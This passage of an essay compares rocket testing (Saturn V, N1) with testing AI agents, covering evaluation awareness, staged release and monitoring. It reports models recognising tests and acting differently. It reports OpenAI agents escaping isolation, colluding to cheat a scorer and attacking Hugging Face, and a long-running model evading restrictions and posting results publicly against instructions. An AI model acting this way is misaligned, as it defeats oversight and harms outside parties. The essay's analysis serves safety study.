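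To see why, take any two of the tools. Both are off in run 1. Each is on in four of the other seven runs, and since four plus four is more than seven, they must be on together at least once. Their sets of four runs also differ, so each tool is on at least once while the other is off. That covers all four possibilities. Here is how it could look for three of the tools:

| Tool | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Run 6 | Run 7 | Run 8 |
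|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail search | off | off | off | off | on | on | on | on |
| File editor | off | on | on | on | off | off | off | on |
| Web search | off | on | on | on | on | off | off | off |

Mail search and the file editor are both on in run 8, mail search and web search in run 5, and the file editor and web search in runs 2 to 4. No run has all three on. Suppose the assistant leaks data only if it reads instructions on a web page, finds a private email and writes the email's contents into a shared file. The eight runs would miss this leak even though they cover every pair of these tools.

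Testers can also cover three-way combinations, but this takes more tests. Twenty tools form 1,140 groups of three, and each group has eight possible settings, so there are 9,120 settings to cover. An arrangement chosen at random has a 7 in 8 chance of missing any particular setting. After 69 random arrangements, the expected number still missing is 9,120 × (7/8)<sup>69</sup>, or about 0.9. Since that average is below one, at least one set of 69 arrangements must cover every setting.

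Testers would need to run each arrangement many times, because a model's output varies from run to run. If a fault appears in one run out of 100 under the right settings, they need about 300 runs of that arrangement for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Repeating all eight arrangements 300 times takes 2,400 runs, or 40 hours at one minute each, which a large company can easily manage.

The million arrangements are therefore a weaker objection to whole-system testing than they seem. A bigger difficulty is that some conditions have no short list of values to test, such as the wording of requests, the contents of a mailbox, the notes in a memory and the length of a pause. The agent in *Agents of Chaos* wiped its email set-up because it lacked a delete tool and because someone kept pressing it to protect a secret. Testing combinations of on and off settings would have covered the missing tool,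 but it would have revealed the problem only if a tester had also thought of the secret.

Some of the system may also belong to other people. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, distinguishes agents that one organisation governs, agents from several organisations that share agreed rules, and agents that meet on the open internet. An organisation can assemble and test the whole system only if it governs all the agents. In the other cases, failures can come from interactions that no single organisation's controls can reach. The email assistant falls partly into the open-internet group once another company's assistant starts answering its emails.

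### Models that recognise a test

A test also loses value if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. In the newest measurement, Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, recognising a test influenced the model's choices in 43 per cent of transcripts. How much this distorts a result depends on whether recognition makes the model behave better or worse.

Suppose a model does harm in 10 per cent of real cases, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognised a random 43 per cent of the test cases, the test would record harm in 5.7 per cent of all the cases. That is a serious underestimate, but it would still alert the company. If the model recognised exactly the cases in which it would otherwise do harm, the test would record no harm.

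In October 2025 Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three families of extreme scenarios, involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. It did not trust the results to represent real behaviour, because the model had often written in its reasoning that it was probably in a test. Anthropic expected that the model had also recognised the scenarios in other cases without writing this down (quoted in Willison, 2025).

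Researchers therefore now look for signs of recognition in a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing text, as well as in what it writes. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, this method found signs that Claude Mythos Preview considered that it might be in a test. The 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2 measures something different, because a model can register the possibility of a test without acting on it. The two figures alone do not show that recognition is increasing.

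In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested, and that its internal activity appeared largely to distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour were modest so far. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5 recognised tests and reasoned about how its work would be graded at significant rates, and that it did not always put this into words.

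Models may be less likely to recognise whole-system tests than artificial scenarios. The clear cases of Mythos Preview recognising a test came mainly from the most extreme scenarios, such as telling the model that another AI had stolen it, and from scenarios that were obviously tests. A request to find a plumber's invoice in a realistic mailbox has far fewer signs of being a test. But Sonnet 5's results make it risky to assume that a model won't recognise a realistic copy.

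### A test that harmed someone else

Adding tools, agents and a fuller copy of the outside world can make a test more realistic, but it also gives the system more ways to cause damage if it gets out. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. Two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the investigation. On 8 July, OpenAI had started experiments with tens of thousands of agents, running on several models, which it intended to work in isolation from one another. About 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack, which lasted several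 days.

SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes the investigators' finding that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that graded the agents' work, so stealing seems not to have been the main aim. Many of the posts on the board were about ways to trick the scorer into giving passes on challenges that agents thought were impossible.

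In Vaid's experiments, published four months later, agents also had tasks they could not pass honestly and could see one another's work. The results make it plausible that the message board in the July test spread the cheating as well as helping the agents organise it. They do not prove this, because Vaid used much simpler tasks and nobody reran the July test without the board.

OpenAI meant to test agents separately, but the isolation failed and they became a much larger system that nobody had planned to test. Testing one agent might have revealed an attempt to trick the scorer, but it could not have revealed 700 agents working together. The incident supports premise 5 in that the failure came from the connections between agents, and running the system exposed it before any public release. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an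 internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

But this was a poor way to find a fault. OpenAI's test damaged another company, whereas an explosion on a rig would mainly have destroyed the N1 programme's own hardware. OpenAI also did not know about the breach until a week afterwards, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), while engineers watching a rocket stage would have known about an explosion within seconds.

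In a similar incident, the UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5 also affected real people and organisations. By September, Anthropic was rating the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low, because it was less certain after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Its August Risk Report had already discussed this uncertainty.

Singapore AISI's remedy is to separate the test more strictly from the outside world. However, a system that cannot reach real websites or other agents is less like the one that customers will use, and a model may more easily recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI mistakenly believed that its agents were isolated, so engineers also need to check the barrier around a test before they start the system inside it.

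## Learning from flight and learning from release

A test realistic enough to be informative can harm outsiders, but an isolated test may be too artificial to trust. A developer could instead release a system cautiously, watch how people use it and fix what goes wrong. According to premise 6 of the N1 argument, this is not an adequate substitute for a whole-system test. Rocket engineers faced the same choice between testing on the ground and discovering faults in flight.

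### Every stage live on the first flight

When George Mueller took charge of NASA's human spaceflight office in September 1963, he inherited a cautious plan for testing the Saturn V. Wernher von Braun's engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama wanted to launch it first with only the bottom stage working, then with two working stages, and finally with all three. *Stages to Saturn* (Bilstein, 1980), a NASA history, reports that this plan would have taken four flights and twelve extra months, and cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

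Mueller thought NASA could not reach the Moon by the end of the decade that way. On 1 November he ordered an "all-up" test. The first Saturn V would fly with every stage live and a complete spacecraft on top, and the third would carry astronauts. One manager remembered "shock and incredulity" among von Braun's senior staff, who had seen many early missiles fail and preferred to add one new thing at a time. Another recalled that neither Mueller nor his opponents could guarantee that they were right, so von Braun decided to share the risk.

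The N1 programme took the same risk, since its rockets also carried working upper stages from the first launch. But Mueller had cut steps only from the flight tests and kept the ground tests. Engineers fired all three stages of the Saturn V on the ground before it flew. Its first-stage engines ran for an average of 650 seconds each on test stands, compared with about 150 seconds in flight. The N1 flew with first-stage (Block A) engines that had never been fired.

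Rehearsals on the launch pad uncovered more faults. A practice countdown for the first Saturn V should have taken about a week, but it took three. Propellant valves in the first stage opened all at once instead of in sequence, and moisture shorted cable connections in the third stage. Crews damaged parts of the second stage by filling its oxygen tanks too fast. Arthur Rudolph, who managed the Saturn V programme, said he wasn't surprised, because so many components were working together for the first time. On 9 November 1967 the rocket flew almost perfectly. Von Braun then admitted to Rudolph that he had never believed such a flight was possible on the first try.

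### A weakness that air had hidden

The second Saturn V flew on 4 April 1968, on the Apollo 6 mission, and had two serious problems that the ground firings had not revealed.

The first was pogo, the lengthwise vibration that Lobanovsky blames for the loss of the fourth N1. Each first-stage engine naturally vibrated about 5.5 times a second. The frequency of the whole rocket changed during flight, peaking at 5.25 times a second about 125 seconds after liftoff. That was close enough to the engines' frequency for the shaking to build up. Testing a single stage on a stand would not have shown this, because the rocket's frequency depends on everything stacked above the engines.

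The vibration on the first flight had been only a mild warning. *Chariots for Apollo*, another NASA history (copied on Apollo Explorer), puts it at a tenth of the acceleration of gravity. The first rocket had carried a crude weight in place of the lunar lander, whereas Apollo 6 carried a test article with a real lander's shape and weight. Engineers had also accidentally tuned two of Apollo 6's engines to the same frequency.

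The second problem was in the upper stages. About four and a half minutes into the second stage's burn, one of its five engines lost thrust and shut down, and another stopped a second later. The rocket still reached a lopsided orbit, but the third stage's single engine then failed to restart.

Temperature readings led investigators to a thin pipe that carried liquid hydrogen to the engine's igniter. They tested pipes of this type on the ground at higher pressures, faster flows and stronger vibration than they expected in flight. The pipes survived, although their bellows, which are flexible, accordion-like sections, buzzed at some flow rates. Then engineers put eight pipes in a vacuum chamber and pumped liquid hydrogen through them at normal rates. All eight broke at the bellows within 100 seconds.

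Bilstein explains that the pipes were cold enough to liquefy the surrounding air, which collected between the bellows and a protective metal braid and damped the vibration. In space there was no air to liquefy. *Chariots for Apollo* agrees that liquid air had protected the bellows on the ground, but describes it as sprayed on for cooling. Bilstein's version is more plausible, because liquid hydrogen is about 60 degrees colder than the temperature at which air liquefies, so nobody would have needed to spray anything. The vacuum test is strong evidence that conditions on the ground had hidden the weakness.

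More firings of the complete stage in ordinary air would therefore have given engineers false confidence. They found the fault by testing one small pipe in a vacuum. Testing in the right surroundings mattered more here than testing all the parts together, which is a problem for an argument that treats a whole-system test as the standard to meet.

The second engine stopped for a different reason. When the engine with the broken pipe began to shut down, the command to close its oxygen valve went to its neighbour instead. Marshall's first report, a week after the launch, included speculation that someone had swapped the wires, according to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*. A test firing in which all five engines ran normally and stopped together could not have exposed this fault, but deliberately stopping one engine during a firing probably would have.

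Engineers then returned to ground testing. They replaced the bellows with bends in the pipe and put helium into cavities in the first stage's oxygen lines to absorb the pogo vibration. Helium had made the vibration worse in four of the first six engine tests in California, while tests at Marshall showed no vibration. By August 1968 both repairs had worked in firings of complete stages. The next Saturn V took three astronauts around the Moon that December.

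Mueller later admitted that Apollo 6 "will have to be defined as a failure", but the flight was also very productive because the rocket survived long enough to reveal faults that appeared only in space or in the complete vehicle. No N1 flew long enough to test an upper-stage engine. Ground firings had removed enough of the Saturn V's faults that its flights could reveal the remaining ones.

### Glushko's stand and SpaceX's boosters

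Glushko, the engine designer who had warned about "rotten engines", took over Korolev's old organisation after the Moon race. RussianSpaceWeb repeats a "legend" that he made the government promise him a stand for testing a full-size rocket. The government did build one at Baikonur, the N1's launch site, for a new heavy rocket called Energia. The stand could also serve as a launch pad, so engineers didn't have to move a finished rocket to a distant test centre.

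Engineers used the complex to fire an Energia test vehicle, No. 5S. According to an RR Auction listing, they repaired one of its oxygen-hydrogen engines with the vehicle still on the stand, then ran the engines again for 390 seconds. An auction listing is a weak source, but RussianSpaceWeb's *Energia facilities* confirms that the complex was for live firings of the rocket's main engines. The listing's details concern the hydrogen engines in Energia's core, so they don't show that the kerosene-burning side boosters ran at the same time.

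The Energia that flew on 15 May 1987 was a different vehicle, No. 6SL, so the long firing had tested the design but not that particular rocket. RussianSpaceWeb's *Site 110 for the N1 Moon rocket and the Energia-Buran* calls the rocket's performance flawless. But the long firing had not tested its payload, a military spacecraft called Polyus, which fell into the ocean after a control system fault made it fire its engines in the wrong direction.

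Energia flew once more, in November 1988, and again succeeded. Two successes are little evidence of reliability, since a rocket that failed half the time would have a one in four chance of succeeding twice in a row. Energia's designers also had engines that could run more than once, which Kuznetsov's bureau could not supply for the N1's flights.

SpaceX is a harder case for premise 6 because it is famous for launching early and learning from what breaks. Yet it also fires Super Heavy, the first stage of its Starship rocket, on the ground. Super Heavy has 33 engines, three more than Block A. SpaceX test-fired a Super Heavy before the thirteenth flight in July 2026 (Dinner, 2026, *SpaceX ignites all 33 powerful engines on Starship booster*) and test-fired boosters again for the next two flights (*SpaceX test-fires Starship Super Heavy booster ahead of critical Flight 14*; Dinner, 2026, *SpaceX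 ignites giant Super Heavy booster engines ahead of daring Starship launch*). It also fired the upper stage's six engines before the fifteenth flight (Wall, 2026, *SpaceX fires up Starship upper stage ahead of landmark Flight 15*).

Starship has flown 15 times. Smith (2026) writes in *Starship IFT-15 is in Orbit* that SpaceX caught the returning booster with the arms of the launch tower on flights 5, 7 and 8. The upper stage first reached orbit on flight 14, on 28 September 2026, after a series of suborbital flights. Xinhua (2026) reports in *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* that on the next flight the upper stage released 26 satellites and circled the Earth for most of a day. The tower caught it on 14 November, the first time it had caught an upper stage.

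The booster on that flight was supposed to return too, but it came down in the Gulf of Mexico. SpaceX said a fuel shortage ended the booster's return burn early, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Catches Starship as Flight 15 Booster Diverts Offshore* (2026). SpaceX can't test on the ground whether a booster will turn round in the air and fly back, so it has to learn some things from flight. But before a launch, it still tests whether the 33 engines will run together.

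### When a test stand is worth its price

Engineers can spend too much on ground testing as well as too little. A simple rule helps to compare the costs.

Suppose a programme expects to lose *a* vehicles without a test stand and *b* vehicles with one, and each loss costs *L*. The stand, including the stages fired on it, costs *S*, and the delay it causes costs *D*. Without the stand, the expected losses cost *aL*. With it, the programme pays *S* + *D* + *bL*. Building the stand is therefore cheaper if

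*S* + *D* < (*a* − *b*) × *L*

or, in words, if the stand and the delay cost less than the vehicles the stand is expected to save.

The rule might apply to the N1 as follows. Costs are in millions of rubles and are illustrative, except the 100 for Voskresenskiy's rig, which comes from the historical record. The stages to be fired on it add 50, so *S* is 150. Suppose each month of delay costs 20 and each lost rocket with its payload costs 100. Suppose also that a ground firing would have had a 90 per cent chance of saving the first flight, 40 per cent for the second, 20 per cent for the third and 40 per cent for the fourth, based roughly on how likely it was to reveal each fault. On average, it would then have saved 1.9 rockets, worth 190.

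That calculation leaves out the launch pad destroyed in July 1969 and the time lost afterwards. The next N1 flew almost 24 months later. If the crash caused 18 months of that delay, at a cost of 360, and rebuilding the pad cost 100, the two losses total 460. A 40 per cent chance of avoiding both adds 184 to the expected saving, raising it to 374.

| Delay caused by the rig | Cost of rig and delay | Saving, counting only rockets | Saving, with the pad and 18 months | Build the rig? |
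|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 630 | 190 | 374 | No |
| 6 months | 270 | 190 | 374 | Only if the pad and lost time count |
| None | 150 | 190 | 374 | Yes |

The first row is close to the official schedule of 1965, and the last two are closer to what happened. With these numbers, the rig pays for itself if it delays the programme by less than about 11 months, and its price matters much less than the length of the delay.

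The calculation overstates the rig's value in one respect, because a rocket saved from one fault might have been lost to another. If all the first N1's engines had kept running, for example, they might have set off the roll and destroyed the rocket anyway. If half of the rockets saved by the rig had later been lost, the saving would fall to 279, and the rig would be worth a delay of only about six months.

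The same rule can justify skipping a test. By Bilstein's figures, the first Saturn V cost about 135 million dollars and its spacecraft another 45 million. If the extra flights in the step-by-step plan had cost, say, 400 million, they would have had to prevent more than two such losses to be worthwhile. Mueller's gamble was reasonable partly because ground testing had already made losses less likely.

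The software equivalent of a test stand is usually cheap. A copied mailbox, for example, survives a failed test and can be reused for the next version. Delaying a product that competitors are also racing to release is more often the expensive part. The N1 programme bore most of the cost of its own crashes, but when an AI assistant deletes a customer's files, the customer bears much of the loss. A developer that counts only its own costs will therefore test too little, even if it applies the rule correctly.

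### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its version of staged release "iterative deployment". OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company once expected AI to jump suddenly from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, the only way to prepare was to practise for the jump by treating even weak systems with great caution. OpenAI took this approach with GPT-2, an early language model that it at first declined to release.

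It now expects a continuous series of improving systems, where people can use what they learn from each one to make the next safer. Releasing them also gives society time to adapt. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

The argument depends on today's system being a good guide to tomorrow's. OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. The first Saturn V flight had seemed to show that pogo was mild, but it was severe on the second, Apollo 6. If a new model can do something that no earlier model could, years of experience with the earlier ones may be little help in predicting how it will use that ability.

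OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) supports the claim that use reveals faults that tests miss. OpenAI gave some of its staff limited, monitored access to a model that can work on one problem for a very long time. The model was more persistent than earlier ones and often looked for ways around restrictions. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this behaviour, so the company paused access.

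OpenAI then turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to keep following its instructions during long jobs. It also built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of a model's actions, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to a forbidden result. The monitor can stop a session and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged those they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access, and by 20 July 2026 it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in several weeks of use.

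This is a good example of staged release working as intended. The replay result is less convincing, because OpenAI used only a small set of situations, drawn from the same incidents that had shaped the safeguards. The safeguards were therefore likely to do well on them. The weeks of further use are better evidence, but only about a problem the company was by then watching for.

OpenAI calls evaluations before deployment "essential" and argues that they need to be combined with monitoring and the ability to pause. This approach is close to SpaceX's, and premise 6 does not count against it. The disagreement is about how much a company should know before it widens access.

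Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, complained that *How we think about safety and alignment* rewrites the company's history and subtly favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). If that is the standard, a company that ran few tests would have little evidence of danger and so little reason to wait. The opposite standard, under which a company must first show that a system is safe, is hard to meet because even a great deal of testing cannot show that a rare failure will never happen.

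### What 3,000 clean trials leave open

Suppose testers give an assistant 3,000 realistic jobs and it completes every one without harm. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)<sup>3000</sup>. For a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, that is 0.999<sup>3000</sup>, or about 5 per cent. The testers can therefore be about 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, but they can't rule out much lower rates. In general, after *n* trials without a failure, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

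A rate of 0.1 per cent sounds small, but in 100 million uses it means 100,000 failures.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible | Failures that rate would cause in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1,000 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

The last row shows why testing cannot give certainty. To be confident of at most one failure in 100 million uses, testers would need three times as many trials as there will be uses. The failure rates are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. But the calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use and that testers recognise every failure, and both assumptions are often false.

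Whether 100,000 failures would be acceptable depends on how much harm each one does. If each wastes 50 dollars' worth of somebody's time, the total loss is 5 million dollars, but if each destroys records worth 20,000 dollars, it is 2 billion. The same test result could justify releasing a writing assistant but not an agent with access to company databases.

Real use produces far more trials than any laboratory can. If people use a product a million times a day, a failure that happens once in 100,000 uses will occur about ten times on the first day. The N1 programme, by contrast, found roughly one fatal fault per launch and lost a rocket each time. A chatbot keeps running after a failure, so many faults can show up in the same afternoon.

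But those failures help only if the developer hears about them. Suppose users report one failure in 50, and engineers need 20 reports to recognise a pattern. About 1,000 failures will then happen before anyone acts. A lower failure rate only spreads them over a longer period. If the product handles a million uses a day and fails in 0.1 per cent of them, the 20 reports will arrive on the first day. If engineers then take 30 days to find the cause and leave the product running, there will be another 30,000 failures.

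Giving the product to 1 per cent of users first slows both the damage and the discovery of failures. With 10,000 uses a day, there would be about 70 failures in the first week and only one or two reports. A company that widened access after a week with so few reports would have learned almost nothing. A monitor that caught half of all failures would have given it about 35 warnings in that week. Staged release therefore depends at least as much on how well a company detects failures as on how slowly it adds users.

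### When staged release works

These calculations suggest four conditions. The harm from each failure has to be small, someone has to notice the failures soon, and engineers have to be able to trace them to a cause. The release also has to be reversible, which means being able to undo the damage as well as withdraw the software.

Apollo 6 met most of these conditions. Nobody was aboard, so the losses were mainly money and time. Flight controllers saw the engines stop, and the rocket sent back enough data for investigators to trace a hydrogen leak from its start 70 seconds into the flight. NASA could not recover the rocket, but it could repair the next one before putting people on it. The second N1 failed the first condition badly when it destroyed its launch pad.

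A chatbot that runs on its developer's servers and only answers questions often meets all four conditions fairly well. Its developer can compare versions and restore an old one, as OpenAI did within days when GPT-4o began to flatter its users. Such a chatbot meets the conditions less well when the harm is hard to see. Some users liked the flattery, and a person who has acted on bad health advice cannot undo that with a better answer the next week. Still, premise 6 is too strong for ordinary faults in such a product. Careful release after reasonable testing is often a better way to find rare failures than making everyone wait through another month of trials.

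#### Published model weights

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run a copy. The developers cannot withdraw those copies. They usually cannot see how people use them, so they may never hear about a failure. If they do, they may not be able to tell whether the model, somebody else's scaffold or a user's further training caused it. A corrected version helps only the people who choose to install it.

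OpenAI's statement of its principles covers part of this problem by recommending that anyone planning to share the weights of increasingly capable models first consider how a malicious person could modify them.

A developer can still release a model in stages, offering it through its own servers for some months before publishing the weights. That would reveal many ordinary faults, but much less about what happens when people remove the safeguards, because the safeguards would still be in place during those months.

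Publishing a model also has advantages. Outside researchers can examine it more closely than they could through a company's interface. A customer with a private copy can keep using the same version, without surprise updates like the ones that disrupted Claude Code. If the model is weak, the possible harm may be so small that it hardly matters that the release can't be undone. But Premise 6 is right about models that could seriously help an attacker. The developer needs to test these before publication, because it cannot repair the release later.

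#### Agents that act on the world

An agent's developer can withdraw the software in minutes, but that doesn't restore a deleted database or recall a sent email. Turning off the assistant that was tricked into sending its owner's invoices to a stranger would protect other users, but it wouldn't help that owner.

Even a quick response may come too late. OpenAI's long-running model was told to post the results of one experiment only on an internal channel, but it also submitted them to a public project where people compete to train a small language model efficiently. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cited it. The disclosure did little harm and may have helped the project. But if the model had posted a customer's private records, withdrawing them would have been just as ineffective.

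Developers can make many actions reversible. An assistant can move files to a recycle bin instead of deleting them, hold outgoing emails for ten minutes and leave payments for a person to approve. Each measure is slightly inconvenient, and users may turn it off, just as the people whose home folders GPT-5.6 deleted had switched off the sandbox. But these measures turn a serious failure into one that staged release can handle.

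When an action can't be undone, more of the learning needs to happen on a copy. Even an imperfect whole-system test can find the common failures, and limits on what the agent may do can reduce the damage from the rare ones. For example, a company could let the agent make only small payments at first and raise the limit only after enough of them had gone through correctly.

#### Use inside the developer

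Letting employees try a model first seems like the ideal way to begin a release, because there are few of them, they know whom to tell when something goes wrong, and the company can stop the trial at once. OpenAI's pause of its long-running model largely followed this pattern.

However, an internal model may have access to valuable code and powerful computers before outside testers have examined it. The number of users is a poor measure of the possible harm if one user can start thousands of agents. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the same month that the company described its success with limited internal access. The harm was not small and the attack was not noticed early, even though no member of the public had used the system.

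Outsiders also learn less about a model's faults when it is used only internally. Customers complain in public when a product gets worse, and those complaints exposed several of the faults in Claude. If an internal model misbehaves, the company decides whether to disclose it. OpenAI chose to publish an account of its long-running model, which other developers can learn from, but the public cannot know how many similar incidents companies have not disclosed.

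A company can reduce these risks by starting with a few agents, giving them little access, and checking the barriers around them before adding more. It should also test the whole system before internal use begins, instead of waiting for the public launch.
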